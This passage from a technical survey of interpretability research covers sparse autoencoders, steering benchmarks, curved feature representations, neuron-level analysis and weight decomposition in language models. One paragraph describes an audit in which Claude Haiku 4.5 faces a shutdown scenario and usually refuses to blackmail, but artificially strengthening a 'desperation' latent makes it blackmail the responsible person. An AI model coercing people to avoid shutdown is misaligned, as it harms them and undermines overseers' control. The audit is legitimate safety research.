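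One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they kept responding to one or a few. The abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as the one for errors in code, are therefore much better evidence of learned features than a high average description score.

### Classification

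If a dictionary contains ready-made concepts, it should help a classifier most when the training data is limited or flawed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B, using scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test inputs unlike the training inputs. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes.

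To test whether this helped, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plentiful data, the practitioner chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Including it also brought no average gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. For wrong labels and changed inputs, where validation scores can be unreliable, they compared the SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression, and it did no better.

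A latent's description can mislead even when it seems accurate. For example, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it never fired on the French phrase.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Letting the SAE probes use latents from every token, instead of only the last one, raised the share of datasets they won on from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

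In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety task. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training prompts. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", though Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

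Classification is also a demanding test for a dictionary, because an ordinary probe can use the whole activation vector, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and learns from labels for the exact concept being tested. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage in this test. The results are strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers but weaker evidence that their latents are wrong.

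### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero overall. The benchmark also tests how well each method detects the concept in text.

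| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses gradient descent to learn one direction for both detection and steering. It steered much better than the SAE latents, so a single direction can steer fairly well if it is trained for steering. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the SAE latents stayed at about 0.16.

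The SAE latents were at a disadvantage because they were matched to concepts using automated descriptions, many of which are shallow or wrong. Choosing latents with labelled examples fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering. Linear probes show the same mismatch, with excellent detection and very poor steering.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent an input score, based on the text that activates it, and an output score, based on its effect on the text the model generates. Latents with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

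Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, filtered latents by this output score and labelled them by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA on several forums, though worse than prompting. Dropping the filter made only a modest difference, so much of the gain probably came from the better labels. But they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so their result covers concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent, not every concept a user might want to steer towards.

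Feature splitting may also make steering less effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that using only the top-scoring latents is not the best choice, and that adding latents split off from the same feature can improve steering.

Anthropic's interpretability team has tried to predict which latents will steer a model's behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two latents that both seem to stand for "green". When the model names the colour of grass, suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The second connects to later latents for the colour codes used in programming. When the question is about the code for green, suppressing the second latent changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF,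 the code for blue.

The test used ten groups of three to five such lookalikes. Only one latent in each group steered the model, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the steering latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
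| Texts, plus the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. Still, in the first row, the texts that activate a latent were barely better than guessing for telling which lookalike affected the answer, even though such texts are the usual basis for naming a latent.

### Discovery and audits

Most of these tests start with a concept that someone has already named, which suits supervised methods. A dictionary can also reveal a concept that nobody has labeled. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Its output often differed from the dataset's labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from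 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

In a dataset of human and AI writing, another latent classified the texts fairly well but fired mainly on punctuation. From this, the researchers noticed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could also have revealed both problems. But they first noticed the problems by looking at latents, and a dictionary can separate several features that a single classifier would combine.

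A dictionary can be useful for discovery without being complete or unique, because researchers can test each candidate feature by other means. An auditor can investigate a suspicious latent, but finding none offers little reassurance, since the dictionary may have missed a rare feature or absorbed it into others, or the feature may appear only when the dictionary is trained with a different seed.

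Goel and colleagues give an example from an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. The researchers found several latents with similar descriptions related to desperation. Only one connected to later latents that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents about discussing it. Strengthening the first latent made the model blackmail the person, but strengthening the others had no effect.

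It would have been hard to label examples for this distinction in advance. The experiment shows that artificially strengthening the latent can cause blackmail, so it is sensible to monitor. It does not show whether the latent would ever become active enough to do so in ordinary use. The same question arose for the dormant routes that DAS can exploit.

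## Features that need more than one direction

Linear probes, CCS and sparse autoencoders all describe a feature by a single direction in activation space. That can fail for a feature such as the hours on a clock. If a network places the twelve hours on a circle, no straight line can keep every hour next to both of its neighbors. Researchers first studied such shapes in small networks, where they could work out the network's complete algorithm.

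### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to become nearly perfect on the rest. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

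The network had learned to add by turning around a circle. Arithmetic modulo 12 shows how. Place the number $a$ at an angle of $30a$ degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the angle for 2. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it uses the formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

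With 9 at (0, −1) and 5 at (−0.87, 0.5), these give (0.5, 0.87), the point for 2. Each possible answer's score is the dot product of its point with this one, which is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

The feature needs both directions. Neither coordinate alone distinguishes all twelve numbers, since the cosine is the same for 1 and 11 and the sine is the same for 1 and 5. A line tilted by 5 degrees gives all twelve different projections, but it ranks them 0, 1, 11, 2, 10 and so on.

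With 113 numbers on one circle, the second-best answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. The network therefore used five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where the number $a$ sits at $360ka/113$ degrees on circle $k$. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle ($k = 14$) but −0.99 on the second ($k = 35$). If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

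Each of the five circles has a cosine and a sine direction in the MLP's activations, which makes ten directions in total. Keeping only these ten halved the network's loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. This is an unusually clean result for interpretability, but Nanda and colleagues found the directions using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and a lot of manual work.

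A Fourier transform also assumes an order for the numbers. In networks that multiply modulo a prime, the usual transform shows nearly all frequencies, as if the network had no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this happens because the numbers are in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from $3^0$. So 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$, and their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so a network can do it by adding angles. A transform that orders the numbers by exponent finds only a few frequencies.

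### Finding the circles with a kernel

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looked for such features without assuming waves. The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by how the network's output $f$ on each would respond to small changes in the weights $W_\mu$:

$$K(x_1, x_2) = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f(x_1)}{\partial W_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f(x_2)}{\partial W_\mu}$$

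With $N$ inputs, this gives an $N \times N$ matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input, as a feature does. Lin conjectured that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features the network has learned. The method uses gradients but doesn't require designing a loss or running gradient descent.

The first test was a network with one hidden layer that adds modulo 29 and uses all 14 possible circles, so each set of waves spans 28 dimensions. The leading eigenvectors fell into two groups of 56. The first group overlapped almost completely with the waves for the first input number (27.54 out of 28), and the second with the waves for the sum (26.53). Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8. In a one-layer transformer that used only two circles, the overlaps were between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4.

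The match with the input numbers is weak evidence, because it was there before training and follows from how the inputs are encoded. The match with the sum is better evidence, since it was small at first and rose fastest around the start of grokking.

Lin then tried the language model Gemma-3-270M on 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. The features were 14 grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, such as being a noun or in the past tense. The best of the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer beat the best of 25 PCA directions on 13 of the 14 properties. For nouns, the eigenvector's AUC was 0.994 and the PCA direction's was 0.964. The exception was the third person, where the eigenvector's AUC was 0.841 and the PCA direction's was 0.859.

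This result is much weaker than the ones on addition. In the small networks, the eigenvectors recovered whole subspaces that the network was known to compute with. In Gemma, single eigenvectors only correlated with yes-or-no labels. Those correlations don't show whether the model represents anything as a circle, and Lin did not test whether changing the model along those eigenvectors would affect its output.

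### Position stored as size

A circle lies in a plane, so DAS can find it if the researcher allows two dimensions. But Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a feature that no subspace can isolate. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens.

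Researchers expected the networks to store a sequence by using a separate subspace for the token at each position. The smallest networks gave a token the same direction wherever it appeared and stored its position in the length of the vector. Decimal digits work similarly. If a, b and c stand for 1, 2 and 3, the sequence "c, a, b" can be stored as 3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 3.12. The largest part determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts it, so the next part becomes the largest. Changing the second token from a to c means adding 0.2 to the stored number, but replacing the whole number with one from another sequence changes every position at once.

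The table shows how often an intervention on the final state produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| DAS, one subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adding a token vector scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

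DAS did work on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so the search itself probably didn't cause its zeros. The scaled intervention is far more restricted than the invertible maps that can fit any algorithm, but it also worked on the large networks, even though those had linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that scaling can imitate the order in which the large networks close their gates. A successful intervention therefore doesn't establish which representation a network has.

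This exception disappeared in larger networks. A small state has little room for the 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they point out that language models also fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so large models may have similar exceptions.

### Days and months in language models

Any two unrelated features also span a plane, so a researcher needs a test for features that really are two-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible because they are independent, and a list of dog breeds with one direction per breed could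 be reducible because the breeds never occur together. A circular feature is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other and both are usually needed.

An SAE that has to reconstruct a circle sparsely tends to learn many latents with similar directions around it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and measured how close each reconstruction was to being reducible. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

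Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 about months. GPT-2 also arranges days and months in circles, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them.

In early layers of the two larger models, moving the point on the circle to another day or month had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector, even though the rest of the vector was set to its average. In Mistral, points were also placed inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on their angle. The phrase "very early on Monday" landed on the Sunday side of Monday. In these interventions, changing the point's position in the plane was enough to control the answer, but the results do not rule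 out other routes that the model normally uses as well.

### A curve that passes for a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text with a fixed line width, which requires it to estimate how many characters are already on the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict this count, and the probe explained 98.5% of the variance. This looks like strong evidence that a single direction represents the count.

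The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A probe along a single direction can recover the count without revealing the twists, just as height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase without showing that the stairs turn.

The curve's turns make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than they would be along a single direction, without the waste of a separate dimension for each count. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain. Replacing the position on the curve within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line.

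Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with the help of a dictionary. They had first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The dictionary contained ten latents that fired on successive, overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55, so usually two were active at once.

The exact shape may matter less. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports training a model's representation of character counts towards a chosen shape. The average line-breaking error was 7.3 characters with an ideal helix, 8.4 with an evenly spaced line, and 4.6 with training on the task itself.

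### What a search for one line reports

The twelve-hour circle shows what each kind of search would find.

| Search | Result on the circle | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that predicts the number, 0 to 11 | It explains 63% of the variance and predicts 4.5 for both 0 and 5 | The errors follow a pattern instead of being random |
| DAS with one direction | Giving 0 the cosine of 3 moves it from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the centre, where there is no number | IIA jumps when the search may use two directions |
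| SAE | Several latents, each active on a few neighbouring numbers | The latents fire in sequence as the number rises |

Applying PCA to the average activation vector for each value of the feature shows the shape of the representation. A straight line needs one component and a circle needs two. This check showed that the character count is represented along a curve, even though the probe for it was excellent. Finding out which dimensions the model uses still requires an intervention.

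In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data that contained known curved shapes. An SAE can capture a shape with a small group of latents that are active everywhere on it, or with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. When the researchers allowed about four active latents, the SAE captured the shapes well. When they allowed fewer, it split each shape among unrelated latents. When they allowed more, many redundant latents fired at each point, and individual latents became less specific.

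Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some of the disappointing results with SAEs. Many sets of latents can cover the same curve, so different starting values can give different dictionaries without either being wrong. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents span reproducible subspaces. Strengthening one latent also pushes the activation vector off the curve, which could make steering unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but they can't explain absorption in data whose features are single directions.

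### Comparing two numbers

Explaining how a model uses a curved representation doesn't always require describing the curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, September 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. The model's number representations were visibly curved, but swapping a single direction was usually enough to reverse the comparison.

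If the base prompt asks for the maximum of 12 and 61, and the source prompt asks for the maximum of 99 and 61, exchanging the direction at the first number makes the model answer 12. The model now treats the first number as the larger one, but still copies that number's digits from the base prompt. This worked on 94% of 400 held-out pairs.

Hindupur and colleagues also traced the later steps. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers have separate directions. Six neurons in that layer compare the numbers within limited ranges, and six neurons in the next layer combine the results.

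They learned the first direction with DAS. An early attempt with 16 examples overfit, with an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but 0.688 on held-out ones, because 16 examples are easy to fit in 3,584 dimensions. They then used 128 examples, and two searches from different starting points found nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.99), both with a held-out IIA of 0.94. For three-digit numbers, the two searches agreed less, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 and IIAs of 0.86 and 0.80.

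The 0.94 still warrants caution because patching the whole activation vector at the same place gave an IIA of only 0.07. By the check that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, an excess this large is a reason to discount the learned effect. The evidence is better one step later, where the two numbers' directions form a plane. Exchanging that plane gave an IIA of 0.810 when the first number differed and 0.948 when the second did, close to the 0.825 and 0.985 for the whole vector.

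This result is compatible with the one on line breaking. A model can find the larger of two numbers using only a direction along which larger numbers lie further out, whereas line breaking depends on the distance between two counts. The numbers in the exchange tests were also at least 10 apart, so a coarse scale would be enough. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered quantities that don't repeat in a cycle. They show that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs them.

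### How common such features are

Nobody has a reliable count of the features that need more than one direction, and the evidence depends heavily on how researchers search for them. Engels and colleagues searched without choosing concepts in advance and found only a few clear cases. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether their clustering missed some, or whether most have more than two dimensions and are hard to recognise.

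Bhalla and colleagues found curved features for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, and moving between the average vectors for two values changed the output smoothly. This is good evidence that concepts that vary continuously often have curved representations. They call curved features ubiquitous, but they chose concepts of this kind and wrote sentences in which little else changed, so their results don't show what share of all features are curved.

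*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) searches more broadly. Its latents sum squared projections onto several directions, so one latent can respond to a region shaped like an ellipsoid. Latents that combine several directions reconstructed language models' activations better, and Dooms and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional shapes are very common. They also warn that autoencoders tend to find whatever geometry their design assumes. This applies to their own method too, though the better reconstruction is some evidence that the shapes are real.

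The same feature can also need a different number of dimensions in different models. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the row number in a table needed three or four dimensions in Gemma models, but only one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The size of a number needed four or five dimensions in every model tested.

If curved features are common, an SAE could also waste much of a large dictionary on them, because it might keep adding latents to a frequent curve instead of finding rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) could not determine whether this happens in practice. In its toy experiments, extra latents soon stopped helping the SAEs when points varied in distance from the centre as well as along the curve. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, which is mildly reassuring.

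## Neurons and weights as alternatives to learned directions

Except for a few shortcuts such as subtracting averages, all the methods described so far run a second optimisation on the trained network, and their results depend partly on it. For example, DAS can exploit a pathway the network never uses, and an SAE's dictionary changes with its random seed. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that this second optimisation may often be unnecessary, because the network's own neurons already represent things a person can name.

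A neuron comes with its own directions. In Llama and Qwen models, each MLP neuron computes an activation $a$ from the residual-stream vector $h$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step and all the other neurons, this is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + a\,w, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The network learned $g$, $u$ and $w$ in training, so researchers don't have to search for them. SiLU works as a soft gate. If $g \cdot h = 3$ and $u \cdot h = -2$, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron adds $-5.7w$. If $g \cdot h = -3$, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only about 0.3. Since an activation can have either sign, researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately.

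### Why the field left neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. In a well-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When that neuron fires, a researcher can't tell from it alone which of the two is in the picture.

Neurons looked less interpretable in language models. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability, and in a 2023 OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, each neuron mixes features arbitrarily, and researchers have to separate them, for example with an SAE, before studying anything.

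Some evidence was more mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes restricted to a few neurons at a time to look for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on InceptionV1's early layers found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family of curve neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

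### The evidence for returning

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the view that neurons are tangled, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this view rested on misread evidence. According to the paper, the late layers of InceptionV1 were messy because of faults in its architecture, and weak tools made them look worse. With later architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none when researchers first studied the original.

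Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room caused the mixtures, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence about one family of image networks, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more things.

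Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Much of the remainder looks like what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new roles from its earlier ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic.

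The 90% depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period, so its score depends on how many of the weaker activations a researcher examines. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the number a rough pointer. The models, tools and definitions all differ from those behind OpenAI's 1.7%, so the two figures don't show that neurons have become fifty times cleaner.

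In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each forward pass, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for "tornado".

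They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions by prediction:

- Given only the description, a language model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- The agents could write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

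The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results because the comparison was with random text. Even a description as vague as "American places" would separate the Colorado neuron's passages from random ones quite well. The simulation test is harder to pass because the description must predict the right activation on each token, and the test also checks the effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best.

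### What a neuron adds

Descriptions of neurons usually start from the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what neurons do to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". Its automated description, written from the inputs, doesn't mention the name.

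In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does, but it weakens the conclusion people drew from that finding. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move the neuron to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

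Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without using labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. This fits the earlier finding that an SAE latent's effect on the output predicts how well it steers better than the text that activates it does. Comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. With dictionaries, the auditor would first have to match up latents between the two models.

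### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. Earlier work had found that circuits made of SAE latents needed far fewer units than circuits made of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this difference arose because the earlier work treated entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Like entries of the residual stream, these need not mean anything individually. When they used the hidden units inside the MLP instead, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about a hundred times smaller.

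The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb form in log odds. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over the dataset and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged. If the whole model's preference is 4, the averaged model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

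Arora and colleagues choose the units using gradients, but without gradient descent. Each unit's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation. To make the slope more reliable, they freeze the nonlinear parts of the network at their current values while computing it. About 200 neurons chosen by these scores gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and SAE circuits needed about the same number of units. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of a question about state capitals.

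The benchmark is narrow. It has four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. The 200 neurons explain only why the model prefers "are" to "is". Setting the other neurons to their average, instead of to zero, keeps any information that all the sentences share, such as that a verb comes next.

### More neurons in larger models

Preserving a model's whole prediction on ordinary text requires many more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%, the increase from the Goodfire paper. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

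In all four families of dense models, which send every token through all their weights, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed was still about 20 times as large.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
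| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The budget itself may cause part of the rise. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms and the test is stricter for them, but this seems unlikely to explain a factor of twenty. The count also doesn't show whether the neurons are individually readable. If they are, a person or an AI agent could look up any one of them, but explaining a single token of the largest Gemma 3 model in full would still involve 286,000 neurons.

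The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues also makes the problem look somewhat smaller than it is, because it omits the shared expert. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B always runs this expert alongside those a router chooses for each token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% is enough to stay within the budget.

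Routing may also make neurons look cleaner. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If these are mostly of one kind, the neuron has little chance to fire on anything unrelated. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

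The choice of text matters for a similar reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that safety researchers want explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The objection seems right, since a neuron's description could predict its activations well on ordinary web text and fail on the inputs an auditor cares about. SAE descriptions have the same weakness, as the "living rooms" latent that missed the French phrase showed, so the objection calls for more demanding tests of neurons but doesn't favor dictionaries.

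Also, even if individual neurons were readable, each would capture only part of some features. The network that added numbers modulo 113 used ten directions in its MLP activations, and no single neuron gives the position on a circle. Attention layers have no neurons in this sense.

### Splitting the weights

Another alternative applies gradient descent to the network's weights instead of its activations. In one version, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compares a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary. A neuron for one clear concept tends to match a few tokens very strongly and most others hardly at all. The method searches for rotations of the weights that make this pattern as pronounced as possible, without needing to run the model on any text.

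Parameter decomposition is more ambitious, as it tries to split all the weights into parts that each do one thing. Reading the weights directly is hard. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly clean features have to interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions. Some features therefore have large weights between them although they are never active together, and a researcher reading those weights will see a connection that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

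Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It needed one full copy of the network's weights for every part, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on each input, and worked only if the researcher guessed how many parts would be active at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a method, SPD, that avoids all three problems.

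SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top, \qquad (U_c V_c^\top)\,h = (V_c \cdot h)\,U_c$$

Each subcomponent projects $h$ onto one direction, $V_c$, and outputs another direction, $U_c$, scaled by the result. It is therefore a pair of connected directions, whereas a probe or an SAE latent describes only a state. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

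Training then repeats these steps:

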